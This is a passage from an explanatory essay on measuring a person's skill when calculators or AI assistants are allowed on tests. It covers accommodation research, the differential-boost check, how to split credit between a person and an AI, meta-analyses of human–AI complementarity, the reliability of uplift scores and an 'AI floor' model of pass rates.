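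- **Inactive:** "A gardener makes a square garden four times as large in area, keeping it square. How many times as much fence does it need?" The answer is twice as much. The student has to see how area and side length are related, and there is nothing to calculate.
- **Neutral:** "A square garden has an area of 144 square metres. How much fence goes round it?" Each side is 12 metres, so the answer is 48. Some students will know the square root of 144, and others will press the key.
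- **Active:** "A square garden has an area of 150 square metres. How much fence goes round it, to the nearest centimetre?" The side is √150, about 12.247 metres, and the answer is 48.99 metres. Finding that root by hand takes a long time and tests a different skill.

In the third version, the calculator does the arithmetic, but the student still has to do the reasoning. A student who thinks that the fence is a quarter of the area will enter 150 ÷ 4 and get 37.5, which is the correct quotient but the wrong answer. If the exam is meant to measure understanding of area and length, the calculator removes a source of construct-irrelevant difficulty. But an exam that allows calculators can't measure whether students can find square roots by hand.

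Examiners can also split a test into parts, so that a school can learn both how students calculate by hand and how they solve problems when a calculator does the arithmetic. NAEP allows calculators on only part of its main mathematics test (Brookings, 2016). The Independent's *Examiners limit calculator use in school maths tests* reported a decision in England to bar calculators from one of two papers for 11-year-olds, amid fears that they were lowering standards.

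### An assistant can take over the reasoning

Several of these lessons apply to AI. People who expect help may prepare less, so a tester has to say in advance which tools will be available. A small change in the average score can hide large changes on particular items, so the tester has to examine each item. Item difficulties estimated without the tool may be wrong when people use it. A separate part of the exam without the tool can show what people do unaided.

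The usual way of redesigning questions does not carry over as easily to AI assistants. For open-book exams, Peh and colleagues describe it as asking students to apply information rather than look it up. This works because a medical textbook can list the causes of chest pain but cannot decide which one a particular patient has. A calculator likewise finds √150, but the student must realise that the garden question needs a square root. An AI assistant can do both parts of the work. A student can paste any of the three garden questions into a current assistant and get the correct answer with the working, so the examiner cannot use the distinction between inactive, neutral and active questions to judge how much of the work the student did.

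O'Neill and colleagues saw this problem begin with ordinary web searches. They argue that someone with computer skills but no medical training should not be able to answer a certification question correctly, and that ChatGPT makes this requirement more pressing. To check it, examiners have to find out how AI alone scores on each question, because they can't tell from whether the answer appears in a textbook.

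AI assistance also changes the effect of a time limit. Looking things up in a book or database takes time, so a doctor who already knows most of the answers has an advantage when time is short. With an AI assistant, pasting in the whole question can be the fastest method and careful checking the slowest, so a tight limit may penalise the people who check.

A calculator also always gives the same answer for the same keystrokes, and examiners assume that the answer is right. An AI assistant can give different answers to the same question, some of them wrong. Test designers have used scripts to standardise other parts of an exam that would vary. In a test of collaboration, for example, a scripted computer program can play the student's teammate. Peh and colleagues argue against scripting the assistant, because a script would remove the errors that a person working with AI has to catch.

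## When does help leave the tested skill intact?

Some students already get help on exams that their classmates don't. A blind student may have the questions read aloud, and a slow reader may get extra time. Testers call this help an accommodation when they intend it to remove an obstacle without changing what the test measures. Research on accommodations offers a simple check that testers could also try on an AI assistant, and good reasons not to rely on that check alone.

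### Access skills and target skills

*Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities*, Lovett's training module for people who run tests, distinguishes target skills, which the test exists to measure, from access skills, which a student needs in order to take part at all. In an exam on test statistics, calculating a margin of error is a target skill, while seeing the page and filling in small circles with a pencil are access skills. Lovett's rule is that accommodations should make up for weak access skills but never for weak target skills.

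On a mathematics test, reading is an access skill, meaning that students need it to understand the questions but are not being tested on it. A teacher may therefore read the questions to a student with dyslexia, who still has to solve them. On a test of decoding, which is the ability to turn written letters into words, reading is the tested skill, so a teacher who reads the words aloud has done the task for the student.

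American testing standards use another word, modification, for a change that means scores can no longer be compared with ordinary ones. Lovett points out that testers often don't know whether a change has had this effect, and treats it as a question to answer with evidence.

### Who should gain from the help

Reading glasses help a long-sighted student in a history exam and do nothing for a classmate with good eyesight. The interaction hypothesis generalises this idea. It holds that a valid accommodation raises the scores of people who need it and leaves other people's scores about the same. To check, researchers test both groups with and without the aid. If *G* is a group's average score with the aid minus its average score without it, they compare the two gains:

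$$D = G_{\text{need}} - G_{\text{other}}$$

The strict hypothesis requires a gain for people who need the aid and almost none for the others. A weaker version, differential boost, allows everyone to gain as long as the people who need the aid gain more, so that *D* is above zero.

Most of the evidence fits only the weaker version of the hypothesis, that an aid helps the students it was designed for more than it helps others. In *The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance*, Sireci, Li and Scarpati reviewed 38 studies of students with disabilities or students still learning English. In most of the relevant studies, all groups gained, and the students the aid was designed for generally gained more. The reviewers proposed revising the hypothesis accordingly. They argued that an aid isn't necessarily unfair if other students also do better with it, because the standard conditions may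 be too strict for everyone. That is a fair defence of the aid, but it is also a reason to offer it to the whole class.

*D* can be positive even if no one gained much. In one study that Sireci and colleagues reviewed, researchers simplified the English in a mathematics test for eighth-graders. The gap between English learners and other students narrowed, but mainly because the other students did worse on the simplified version.

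### Extra time and reading aloud

Researchers usually report gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. A gain of 0.3 would move a student from the middle of a typical group to about the 62nd percentile. *A Meta-Analysis of Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities* (Vanchu-Orosco, 2012) combined 34 studies of various accommodations. Sireci and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Chiu and Pearson that gave separate figures for extra time. *Rethinking “Standardization” for NAEP to Increase Equity and Access* (Tindal, 2025) gives more recent figures, covering Gregg and Nelson's work on extra time and *A Meta‐Analysis of Research on the Read Aloud Accommodation* (Buzick and Stone, 2014).

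| Help | Source | Gain, students with disabilities | Gain, other students | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Various | Vanchu-Orosco | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Extra time | Chiu and Pearson | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Extra time | Gregg and Nelson | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Reading aloud, mathematics | Buzick and Stone | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

Extra time helps almost everyone, and it helps students with disabilities somewhat more. Results vary a lot around these averages, though. In Vanchu-Orosco's analysis, the accommodation accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation in results among students with disabilities, while features of the test accounted for about 35 per cent.

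The average gain from offering help includes people who never used it. In one 2024 study covered by NCEO's *A Summary of the Research on the Effects of K–12 Test Accommodations*, an annual review by an American research centre, 930 eighth-graders with learning disabilities had 90 minutes for a 30-minute mathematics test, but only 250 used the extra time. Those 250 scored higher than similar students who had no extra time, and the other 680 scored lower. Students were not randomly assigned to use the time, so persistence may explain part of the difference. An average gain from AI access will mix users and non-users in the same way.

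NCEO also found that researchers compare scores less often than they did a few years ago and more often study how schools choose accommodations and what people think of them. Much of the experimental evidence on differential boost is therefore fairly old.

The clearest support for the strict hypothesis comes from a randomised experiment with third-graders in Texas, some with dyslexia and some with average decoding skills. All took the same state reading test, either normally or in two sessions with an adult who read the proper nouns and comprehension questions aloud. Only the children with dyslexia benefited. Their odds of passing rose sevenfold, which would raise a pass rate of 30 per cent to 75 per cent. The children still had to read the passages themselves, so it is more plausible that the help left most of the tested skill intact.

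Fletcher, Francis and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of a bundled accommodations package on high-stakes testing*, tried a similar package with seventh-graders and got a less clear result. Poor and average readers both gained, with no significant difference between their gains. But the average readers who got no help did unusually badly on the experimental test, though not on the real state test. The apparent gain among average readers may therefore have come from the unaided group's low scores rather than from the help.

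Buzick and Stone's analysis of reading aloud counts against using differential boost as a test of validity. On reading tests, students with disabilities gained 0.56 standard deviations on average, and other students gained less. On mathematics tests, both groups gained little, and Buzick and Stone found no evidence of a differential boost. Reading aloud therefore passed the validity test in reading, where it may supply the tested skill, and failed it in mathematics, where it usually doesn't.

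Sireci (2008), in *Validity Issues in Accommodating Reading Tests*, concluded that reading aloud probably changes what a reading test measures, since a student who listens to a passage shows that they understand speech. A school that wants to measure comprehension whether students read or listen could reasonably disagree. The small gains in mathematics don't count against reading mathematics tests aloud, because "students with disabilities" is a broad group, and many of its members may have had no trouble reading the questions.

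### One pattern, two kinds of AI help

Suppose a school gives its students a mathematics test in English, then a matched test on which they can use an AI. The school groups the students by their scores on the first test. The weak solvers' scores rise from 30 to 75 per cent, and the strong solvers' scores rise from 75 to 80. The gains are 45 and 5 points, so *D*, the difference between them, is 40. By the standard of differential boost, the AI looks like an excellent accommodation.

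The AI might only have translated the questions. Suppose the weak solvers understood the English in 40 per cent of the questions and solved 75 per cent of those, so their unaided score was 30 per cent (0.40 × 0.75). The strong solvers understood 15 questions out of 16 and solved 80 per cent of those, so they scored 75 per cent. Once the AI translates everything, the weak solvers score 75 per cent and the strong solvers 80 per cent. The weak solvers could already do the mathematics, so the assisted score describes their skill better than the unaided one.

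The AI might also have solved the problems itself. Suppose it gets 75 per cent right no matter who pastes in the questions. The weak solvers, who can solve only 30 per cent on their own, accept every answer and score 75. The strong solvers correct one in five of its mistakes and never overrule a correct answer, so they score 75 + 0.20 × 25 = 80. All four averages are the same as before, but the weak solvers' 75 now measures the AI's ability instead of theirs.

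A tool that does the whole task will in fact always produce a differential boost. If everyone submits the AI's answers, everyone's assisted score equals the AI-alone score, *A*. Writing *U* for each group's unaided score:

$$D = (A - U_{\text{weak}}) - (A - U_{\text{strong}}) = U_{\text{strong}} - U_{\text{weak}}$$

*D* then equals the original gap between the groups, however good the AI is. If *A* is 75 in the school's case, the weak solvers gain 45 points and the strong solvers gain nothing, which satisfies even the strict hypothesis. For the same reason, a trial finding that novices gain more from AI than experts do, or that AI narrows the gap between them, doesn't show whether the AI removed an obstacle or did the work.

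*Keeping Score for All* (2004), a report by an expert committee of the US National Research Council, makes the same objection using the example of a spelling test on which students may ask for a dictionary. In this example, English learners improve and native speakers don't, perhaps because the native speakers didn't ask for the dictionary or had little room to improve. The result satisfies the interaction hypothesis, but the test now measures something quite different from spelling.

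Using the check to choose who gets help would make matters worse when the help is an AI that solves the problems. Sireci and colleagues describe a study in which Fuchs and colleagues gave a student with a learning disability an accommodation only if the student gained clearly more from it than students without disabilities typically did. This is a sensible way to avoid giving students extra time they don't need. But the same rule would give the AI to the students who were worst at solving the problems, and they would then get credit for its answers.

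### When there is no room to improve

A ceiling effect, where scores have no room to rise, can create a differential boost by itself. Runyan gave a reading test to 16 college students with learning disabilities and 15 without, and recorded their scores at the 20-minute limit and again when they finished. Only the students with learning disabilities gained significantly. Zuriff later objected that anyone who had finished within 20 minutes had no chance to improve.

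Percentage scores can mislead even when nobody reaches 100. On the logistic curve from item response theory, the weak solvers' rise from 30 to 75 per cent equals about 1.95 points of ability. The same gain in ability would take the strong solvers from 75 to about 95 per cent. An aid that helped both groups equally on the ability scale would therefore raise the weak solvers' score by 45 percentage points and the strong solvers' by 20, a differential boost of 25 points.

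The school's strong solvers reached only 80 per cent, so the shape of the curve can't explain the whole difference. But if one question in five was too badly worded for anyone to answer, 80 was the highest possible score, and the AI may have helped the strong solvers far more than the test could measure. The school could check this by replacing the faulty questions and adding harder ones. It would also need to know what the AI scores on its own, because students who accept every answer it gives can't do better than that.

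### Which skill the tool supplies

Dembitzer and Kettler (2018), in *Testing Adaptations*, recommend starting with the test and the student rather than with score gains. The tester considers which access skills the student lacks, finds changes that could make up for them, and then analyses whether those changes affect the skill the test is meant to measure. For the mathematics test, the school would list the steps in answering a question, such as reading the English, choosing a method and carrying it out, then check which of them the AI performs.

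Translating a mathematics test leaves the tested skill intact if it changes only the language. An AI translator may also add hints. It might turn a question about how much fence a garden needs into "find the perimeter", which reveals what to calculate. The school could have the AI translate all the questions beforehand and ask mathematics teachers who speak both languages to remove any hints. A student who can chat with the assistant during the test could still ask it to explain a question, and a good explanation may contain most of the solution.

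A human helper may also change what a test measures. Tindal describes a 2014 analysis by Li in which having a person read mathematics questions aloud helped students with and without disabilities. When a computer or recording read the questions, the gains were small for students with disabilities and almost zero for the others. A person may keep students on task or give hints through tone and emphasis. The analysis doesn't show which explanation is right, but an AI that answers questions has more opportunities than a recording to help with the tested skill.

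Very high scores can also be a sign of too much help. Sireci and colleagues report that, in Kentucky's state tests in the 1990s, some groups of students with intellectual disabilities who received accommodations outscored students without disabilities. Common accommodations included paraphrasing questions and writing down students' answers. Some helpers probably did part of the task, although the test results alone can't prove it.

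Legitimate help doesn't always raise scores. In a study of mathematics booklets printed in both English and Spanish, native Spanish speakers who had at least three years of schooling in English did slightly worse with the bilingual version than with the English one. Students who learned their mathematics in English may not know the Spanish terms. An AI translator could therefore be a valid aid for these students without raising their scores.

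The school grouped its students by their scores on the test it wanted to interpret, so it could not tell poor English from poor mathematics. It could learn more by measuring English reading separately and testing mathematics in each student's strongest language. Translation should then help poor readers of English at any level of mathematical skill, but not weak mathematicians who read English well. An AI that solves the problems should help weak mathematicians regardless of their English.

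Weston studied the effect of reading a fourth-grade mathematics test aloud to students. Students with learning disabilities gained 0.64 standard deviations, and other students gained 0.31. Better readers gained less, and the help made more difference to word problems than to plain calculations. The last two results suggest more directly than the gap between the groups that the help removed a reading obstacle.

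### Whether questions keep their relative difficulty

If translation merely removes the language obstacle, the students who receive it should find the same questions hard as students who had no such obstacle. An AI solver has its own pattern of strengths and weaknesses. The weak solvers' average of 75 per cent might break down as follows in the two cases:

| Question | Strong solvers, unaided | Weak solvers, AI translates | Weak solvers, AI solves |
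|---|---|---|---|
| Simple percentage | 95 | 94 | 90 |
| Linear equation | 85 | 86 | 95 |
| Angle in a blurred diagram | 70 | 69 | 20 |
| Proof in several steps | 50 | 51 | 95 |
| **Average** | **75** | **75** | **75** |

When the AI translates, the weak solvers' results closely follow the strong solvers'. When the AI solves the questions, the long proof becomes one of the easiest, and the blurred diagram becomes by far the hardest because the AI misreads it.

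Assisted results should be compared with those of people who face no obstacle, not with the weak solvers' own unaided results. Translation should change the unaided results, because it makes wordy questions much easier and leaves a bare equation almost as it was. A changed order of difficulty is also stronger evidence than an unchanged one, because an AI might happen to do badly on the same questions as people do, and its answers would then look like a capable student's.

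Counting the dimensions behind the answers, as Lipner and colleagues did for the doctors' exam, has a similar limit. Sireci cites a study in which the same two-dimensional model fitted reading and language tests whether or not someone read them aloud. This suggests that reading the tests aloud did not change what they measured. Sireci still judged that reading aloud probably does change what reading tests measure, partly because few researchers had done such studies.

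### Whether scores predict the same outcomes

The National Research Council recommends comparing scores with something outside the test. If aided and unaided scores mean the same thing, they should have the same relationship to later grades or to an independent measure of the skill.

Extra time on the SAT seems to have produced a differential boost, helping students with learning disabilities more than students without disabilities, especially in the verbal section. Students with learning disabilities who first took the test normally and then retook it with extra time gained 38 points in mathematics and 45 in the verbal section. Other students gained about 12 or 13 points in each section just from retaking the test, which leaves roughly 26 and 32 points. The estimated gains for students without disabilities who had 50% more time were 20 points in mathematics and 10 in the verbal section.

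But research from the 1980s found that students with learning disabilities who took the SAT with extra time later got lower college grades than their scores predicted. The gap grew with the extra time allowed, and students could take up to 12 hours on a three-hour test. Their college grades were consistent with their school grades, so the National Research Council suggests that very generous time limits had inflated the scores. A later study also found that scores predicted higher grades than students earned overall, but hardly so for women, and it couldn't adjust for differences in the courses that students took.

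Good outside measures can be hard to find. Weston compared mathematics scores with teachers' ratings and found only slight evidence that scores from the read-aloud version matched the ratings better. The National Research Council warns that such ratings are not very reliable, so a weak match may be due to poor ratings as much as to a poor test.

In the mathematics example, the school could follow its students into a later course that provides translated materials but no help with solving. If the AI only translated, the weak solvers should do about as well in that course as students with good English who scored 75 per cent alone. If the AI solved the problems, they should do about as well as those who scored 30 per cent alone. The course would have to keep the AI solver out of its assignments and exams, because otherwise the students' inflated test scores might predict their inflated grades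 very well.

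## How can a result be divided between the person and the AI?

To divide a result, a tester needs to know what would have happened without the person, without the AI and without either. Suppose Lena, a trainee accountant, answers multiple-choice questions about tax, each with four options. Someone who knows nothing gets 25 per cent right by guessing. Over a very long series of questions, the results in per cent are:

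| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Without Lena** | 25 (guessing) | 70 (AI alone) |
| **With Lena** | 40 (Lena alone) | 80 (both) |

The differences between these four cells answer different questions:

| Difference | Points | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 40 − 25 | 15 | What Lena knows without help |
| 70 − 25 | 45 | What the AI can do without her |
| 80 − 40 | 40 | What Lena gains from having the AI |
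| 80 − 70 | 10 | What the AI's results gain from having Lena |

Lena's uplift is the 40 points she gains compared with having no AI. Complementarity means that the person and AI together score higher than either does alone, and Lena and her AI beat the better of their solo scores by 10 points. If the AI alone had scored 90, her uplift would still be 40, but her involvement would make the result 10 points lower than the AI's own. A study that fills in only the bottom row of the first table can measure uplift but can't detect complementarity.

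*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes a pair of experiments by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which the two measures gave different results. Participants used the same interface for both tasks, and the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time in each. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, an uplift of 14 points that still left them below the AI alone. On pictures of birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI, an uplift of only 9 points, but a higher score than either people or the AI achieved alone.

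### Splitting the credit

Lena and the AI together score 55 points above guessing. Her share of those points depends on whether we count her or the AI first. If we count Lena first, she gets 15 points and the AI gets 40. If we count the AI first, it gets 45 and she gets 10.

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, averages over all the possible orders. With two contributors there are only two orders:

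$$\text{Lena} = \frac{15 + 10}{2} = 12.5 \qquad \text{AI} = \frac{45 + 40}{2} = 42.5$$

*Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) lists the four conditions behind this rule. The shares must add up to the total, contributors who always add the same amount must get the same share, and anyone who never adds anything must get nothing. Finally, if two projects are counted as one, each contributor's share must be the sum of their shares in the two. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets all four conditions.

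Lena's 12.5 points depend partly on which conditions someone chooses for the proof. Without the last condition, a tester could divide the 55 points in proportion to what she and the AI each gain alone, which would give her 13.75. Her share would also change if the tester compared her with someone who hands in a blank sheet and scores 0. She would then get 25 of the 80 points, or 31 per cent of the credit instead of 23.

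The average also isn't the figure anyone needs to make a decision. An employer who already has the AI needs to know that hiring Lena would add 10 points, and one who already employs Lena needs to know that buying the AI would add 40.

The Shapley value can even give people credit for work they didn't do. Daniel, the job applicant who pasted everything into the assistant, got 5 of 20 tasks right alone and 14 with the assistant. The assistant also got 14 without him. Measured from zero, his Shapley credit is (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 tasks, all of it for skill that he has but didn't use.

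Paying people by such a rule could also discourage them from using the AI. If Lena ignored the AI, she would score only 40, but she would get credit for all 15 points above guessing, more than the 12.5 she gets for a joint score of 80. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) prove in *It Pays to Brag?* that when a creator can reach a result in several ways, the Shapley value and a wider family of rules for sharing credit can reward the creator most for choosing the way that is worst for everyone.

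One rule that avoids this problem divides the total equally among everyone who could have contributed, whether or not they did. Lena would then get 27.5 points if she worked with the AI and 7.5 if she ignored it. That gives her a good reason to use it, but an equal split doesn't estimate how much she contributed.

### The interaction depends on the scale

An interaction is the difference between the joint result and the result expected from adding the two separate effects. Lena's knowledge adds 15 points to the guessing score of 25, and the AI adds 45, so the expected score is 85. Together they score 80, so the interaction is −5 percentage points. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, which deals with trials of two treatments at once, gives this calculation alongside versions based on ratios and odds.

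The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Their logarithm is the scale on which the logistic curve measures ability. For the four cells, the log-odds are −1.10 for guessing, −0.41 for Lena, 0.85 for the AI and 1.39 for both. The interaction is

$$1.39 - (-0.41) - 0.85 + (-1.10) \approx -0.15$$

On this scale, the prediction is a score of about 82 per cent, so Lena and the AI fall short by less.

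The interaction becomes positive if it is calculated from proportional cuts in wrong answers. Guessing produces 75 per cent wrong answers. Lena's knowledge cuts this by a fifth, to 60 per cent, and the AI cuts it by three fifths, to 30 per cent. If both cuts applied in turn, 75 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 24 per cent of answers would be wrong, and the score would be 76. Lena and the AI together score 80, which is 4 points higher.

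Each prediction rests on an assumption about how the two work together. Suppose that Lena and the AI each either know an answer or guess, and that together they always follow whichever one knows. To score 40 out of 100 alone, Lena must know 20 answers and guess a quarter of the other 80 correctly. The AI must know 60 to score 70. If they never knew the same answer, together they would know 80 and guess 5 more correctly, for a score of 85. If what one knew were unrelated to what the other knew, they would both know 12 of the answers, so together they would know 68 and guess 8 more correctly, for a score of 76. Whether a joint score of 80 is disappointing or impressive therefore depends on how much overlap the tester expected.

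*Annual Research Review*, an article on developmental disorders, warns that even the direction of an interaction can change with the scale used to measure it. It also reports general agreement that absolute differences suit public health, where the number of people affected matters. By the same reasoning, percentage points suit an uplift study of how many more people would succeed at a dangerous task. A researcher studying how people and AI combine their knowledge may need another scale.

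A claim that AI helps weaker people more must therefore also specify a scale. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, if two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the additive scale, the ratio scale, or both. Complementarity depends less on the choice of scale, because 80 is higher than 70 on every scale that keeps the scores in order.

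### What experiments have found

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that reported results for people alone, AI alone and both together. Most of the AI systems were not generative. The same three researchers later built a system of AI agents that finds new experiments and updates the analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) gives the system's results up to 26 October 2026, which cover only generative AI and come from 420 papers.

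Both analyses use Hedges' *g*, the difference between two means, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. A positive number means that the person and AI together did better than the alternative. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Person and AI together, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
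| The better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

On average, then, AI gave people a clear uplift, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone.

The average in the 2024 analysis combines two opposite patterns. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which would fit the results for birds and hotel reviews.

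They also compared the combination with the AI alone. The average effect of adding a person was positive but not statistically significant (*g* = 0.30, from −0.03 to 0.62). The effect was strongly positive where people were better than the AI and negative where they were worse, so the average doesn't describe either case well.

The comparison with the better of the two is slightly biased against the combination. Researchers pick the better one from the same results they then use as the standard, so they are more likely to pick whichever had good luck. The bias is largest when the two are nearly equal. It can't explain much in a case like the hotel reviews, where the AI was 18 points ahead of people working alone.

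The type of task mattered too. In 336 of the 370 comparisons, the task was to choose an option or give a number, and the person and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). In the other 34, which involved tasks such as writing or making images, together they did better (*g* = 0.19), although that gain was not statistically significant on its own.

The 2026 analysis covers far more experiments, but it provides less evidence on complementarity than its size suggests. Only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons included a result for the AI alone, so more than nine in ten can show only uplift. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed outlying experiments, the shortfall shrank from −0.35 to −0.20. They also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. Since the analysis accepts only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, many of the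 models in it are probably older than those people were using by October 2026.

Complementarity can still be common in some settings when the average is negative. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone, because people and AI made different mistakes. The study is good evidence for combining independent opinions, but it doesn't show how well one doctor would perform with one AI assistant.

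### From a group's average to one person

Suppose a hundred trainees take Lena's test with the AI and average 80, while the AI alone scores 70. Each trainee might add 10 points. Or half might score 100 and the other half 60, so that 50 trainees add 30 points each and the other 50 each lower the AI's score by 10. The average contribution is 10 points in both cases.

A randomised trial that gives the AI to some people and not others has the same limit. It can estimate the average uplift well, but it tests each person in only one condition. To estimate Lena's own uplift, the tester has to test her both with and without the AI, using many questions.

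If Lena and the AI together answer 20 questions and the AI alone answers another 20, the 10-point difference between their scores has a standard error of about 14 points, assuming the answers are independent. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 150 questions of each kind. The tester can easily run the AI alone on many more questions and measure its 70 per cent almost exactly, but Lena would still have to answer about 64 questions with the AI to reach a standard error of 5 points. Her 40-point uplift is much easier to detect, because with 20 questions alone and 20 with the AI it is nearly three times its standard error.

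Comparing one person's uplift with another's is harder still. A classical model of test scores, which Peh and colleagues summarise, treats each score as a true score plus random error. Suppose that a test without AI and a test with AI each have a reliability of 0.8 and a variance of 1, and that their scores correlate at 0.6. Each score then has an error variance of 0.2, a fifth of the total. Uplift is the difference between the two scores, and because their errors are independent, the error variances add up to 0.4. The total variance of the difference is 1 + 1 − (2 × 0.6) = 0.8. Half of the variance in measured uplift is therefore error, so its reliability is only 0.5.

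In general, for two tests with equal variances and the same reliability ρ, whose scores correlate at *r*, the reliability of the difference is

$$\rho_{\text{difference}} = \frac{\rho - r}{1 - r}$$

Subtraction removes most of what the two scores share, which is largely the person's real skill, and keeps the errors of both. The Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliability changes with the length of a test, gives these results for the same example:

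| Questions in each condition | Reliability of each score | Reliability of the uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

A person would have to answer 160 questions in all for the uplift to be as reliable as a single score from 20.

The other difference, the assisted score minus the AI-alone score, avoids this loss. If everyone uses the same AI on the same questions, the tester subtracts the same number from every score, so the contributions are exactly as reliable as the assisted scores and rank people in the same order.

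Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, use a statistical model that gives each person one ability for working alone and another for working with AI. They had 2,072 unaided answers from 667 people, or about three each. A model can pool data from many people to estimate how such abilities vary, but three answers reveal little about any one person. Riedl and Weidmann claim that the two abilities are distinct across the population, but they don't extend this claim to any individual's rank.

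### Order, questions and luck

A trainee can't answer the same question twice as if it were new, so the tester needs two matched sets of questions. Half the trainees should take set A alone and set B with the AI, and the other half should take set A with the AI and set B alone. Otherwise a difference in difficulty between the sets will look like an effect of the AI.

The order of the conditions can also distort the measured gain. Suppose practice adds 6 points to whichever set comes second. Trainees with Lena's scores who work alone first will go from 40 to 86 and seem to gain 46 points from the AI. Those who start with the AI will score 80 and then 46 alone, so they will seem to gain 34. If half the group takes each order, which researchers call counterbalancing, the average gain is the correct 40 points.

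Counterbalancing corrects the group's average but not the individual results. Two trainees with the same true uplift would still appear to differ by 12 points if they took the conditions in different orders. A tester can compare them by giving both the same order. To also estimate each person's uplift correctly, the tester can use four sets in the order alone, AI, AI, alone, which cancels the practice effect if it grows steadily.

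Even counterbalancing fails if working with the AI teaches people something that working alone does not. Suppose there is no general practice effect, but trainees who start with the AI learn enough from its explanations to score 50 alone afterwards instead of 40. Their apparent uplift is 30 instead of 40, and the counterbalanced average is 35. The tester could leave a longer gap between sessions, but people may still remember what they learned. Comparing only the first sessions of the two groups avoids the problem, but the tester can then no longer compare each person's scores with and without the AI.

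In Riedl and Weidmann's data, everyone worked alone before working with the AI. Riedl and Weidmann used another 3,056 answers to check for effects of practice and fatigue, and concluded that the order did not produce their main results.

Testing many people doesn't make up for using few questions. Riedl and Weidmann also reanalysed experiments in which 1,621 people received AI advice but couldn't talk with the AI. When they treated the questions as a sample from a larger pool, people and AI together still did better than the better of the two alone on two classification tasks. On a logical reasoning task, Riedl and Weidmann could no longer conclude that this advantage would hold for new questions.

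Variation in the AI's answers is another source of error, as Peh and colleagues point out. An AI that scores 70 per cent on average may always get the same 14 of 20 questions right, in which case everyone who only pastes will score 70. Or it may have a 70 per cent chance on each question each time it is asked, in which case nearly a quarter of the people who only paste will match or beat Lena's average of 80 by luck. The tester can distinguish these cases by running the AI several times on each question, with the same version and settings that the trainees will use.

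Those extra runs make the AI-alone score more precise, but they don't remove the luck from Lena's score, because she saw only one set of answers. The tester could give everyone the same stored answers, but would no longer be testing how well Lena asks her own questions. If she is to use the AI freely, the test needs more questions so that lucky and unlucky answers can balance out.

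## What can be learned about the person on tasks the AI can do alone?

Daniel gets about seven in ten of the company's tasks right by pasting, so a correct memo from any applicant is weak evidence of skill. The more often pasting works, the weaker the evidence. In November 2026, Peh and colleagues built a statistical model that lets testers calculate, before any candidate sees a task, how much they can still learn about the person from it.

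### The AI floor

A cheap strategy is a way of answering that takes very little effort and uses none of the skill that the test should measure. The simplest is to send back the AI's reply unchanged. A candidate can also paste the task in pieces, relay each new message to the AI as it arrives, or make purely mechanical edits to the reply. The AI floor of a task, written *c*, is the pass rate of the cheap strategy that works best with the AI version and instructions that candidates will have.

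The model rests on a simplifying assumption. Anyone who can do the human part of a task passes it, and anyone who can't falls back on the cheap strategy and passes with probability *c*. Let *F* be the chance that a person can do the human part, which rises with ability along the logistic curve. The chance of passing is then

$$P = F + (1 - F)c = c + (1 - c)F$$

If no low-effort strategy beats plain pasting, the company's tasks have an average floor of 0.7. Suppose Ruth can do the human part of two thirds of them. She passes those, and with the assistant's help she passes 70 per cent of the rest, so she passes 90 per cent in all. Someone with no skill passes 70 per cent. On tasks with a floor of zero, the same two people would pass 67 and 0 per cent, so the floor has shrunk the gap from 67 points to 20.

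Psychometricians already use this formula for multiple-choice tests, where *c* allows for guessing. For example, *Optimal Item Calibration in the Context of the Swedish Scholastic Aptitude Test* applies it to a university admissions test. The number of options determines how often a blind guess succeeds, but an AI floor can be anywhere from 0 to 1. When it is close to 1, almost everyone passes.

### What the floor costs

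Statisticians measure how much a task reveals about ability by its Fisher information. The more information a test contains, the smaller the error in the estimate of a person's ability. For a success curve *P* with slope *P*′, the information is

$$I = \frac{(P')^2}{P(1 - P)}$$

If the discrimination is 1, a task without a floor has information *F*(1 − *F*). A floor flattens the slope to (1 − *c*)*F*(1 − *F*) and makes the chance of failing (1 − *c*)(1 − *F*). Putting these into the formula gives

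$$I = \frac{(1 - c)F}{P} \times F(1 - F)$$

The fraction in front is the share of the information that remains. When a person's ability equals the task's difficulty, *F* is one half and *P* is (1 + *c*)/2, so the share is (1 − *c*)/(1 + *c*).

With a floor of 0.5, only a third of passes depend on skill. Among 100 such candidates, fifty can do the human part, and all of them pass. The other fifty copy, and 25 of them pass. Of the 75 passes, 25 come from candidates who copied, and another 25 come from skilled candidates who would also have passed by copying. Only the remaining 25 depended on skill.

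| AI floor | Information left | Tasks needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90% | 1.1 times as many |
| 0.10 | 82% | 1.2 times |
| 0.25 | 60% | 1.7 times |
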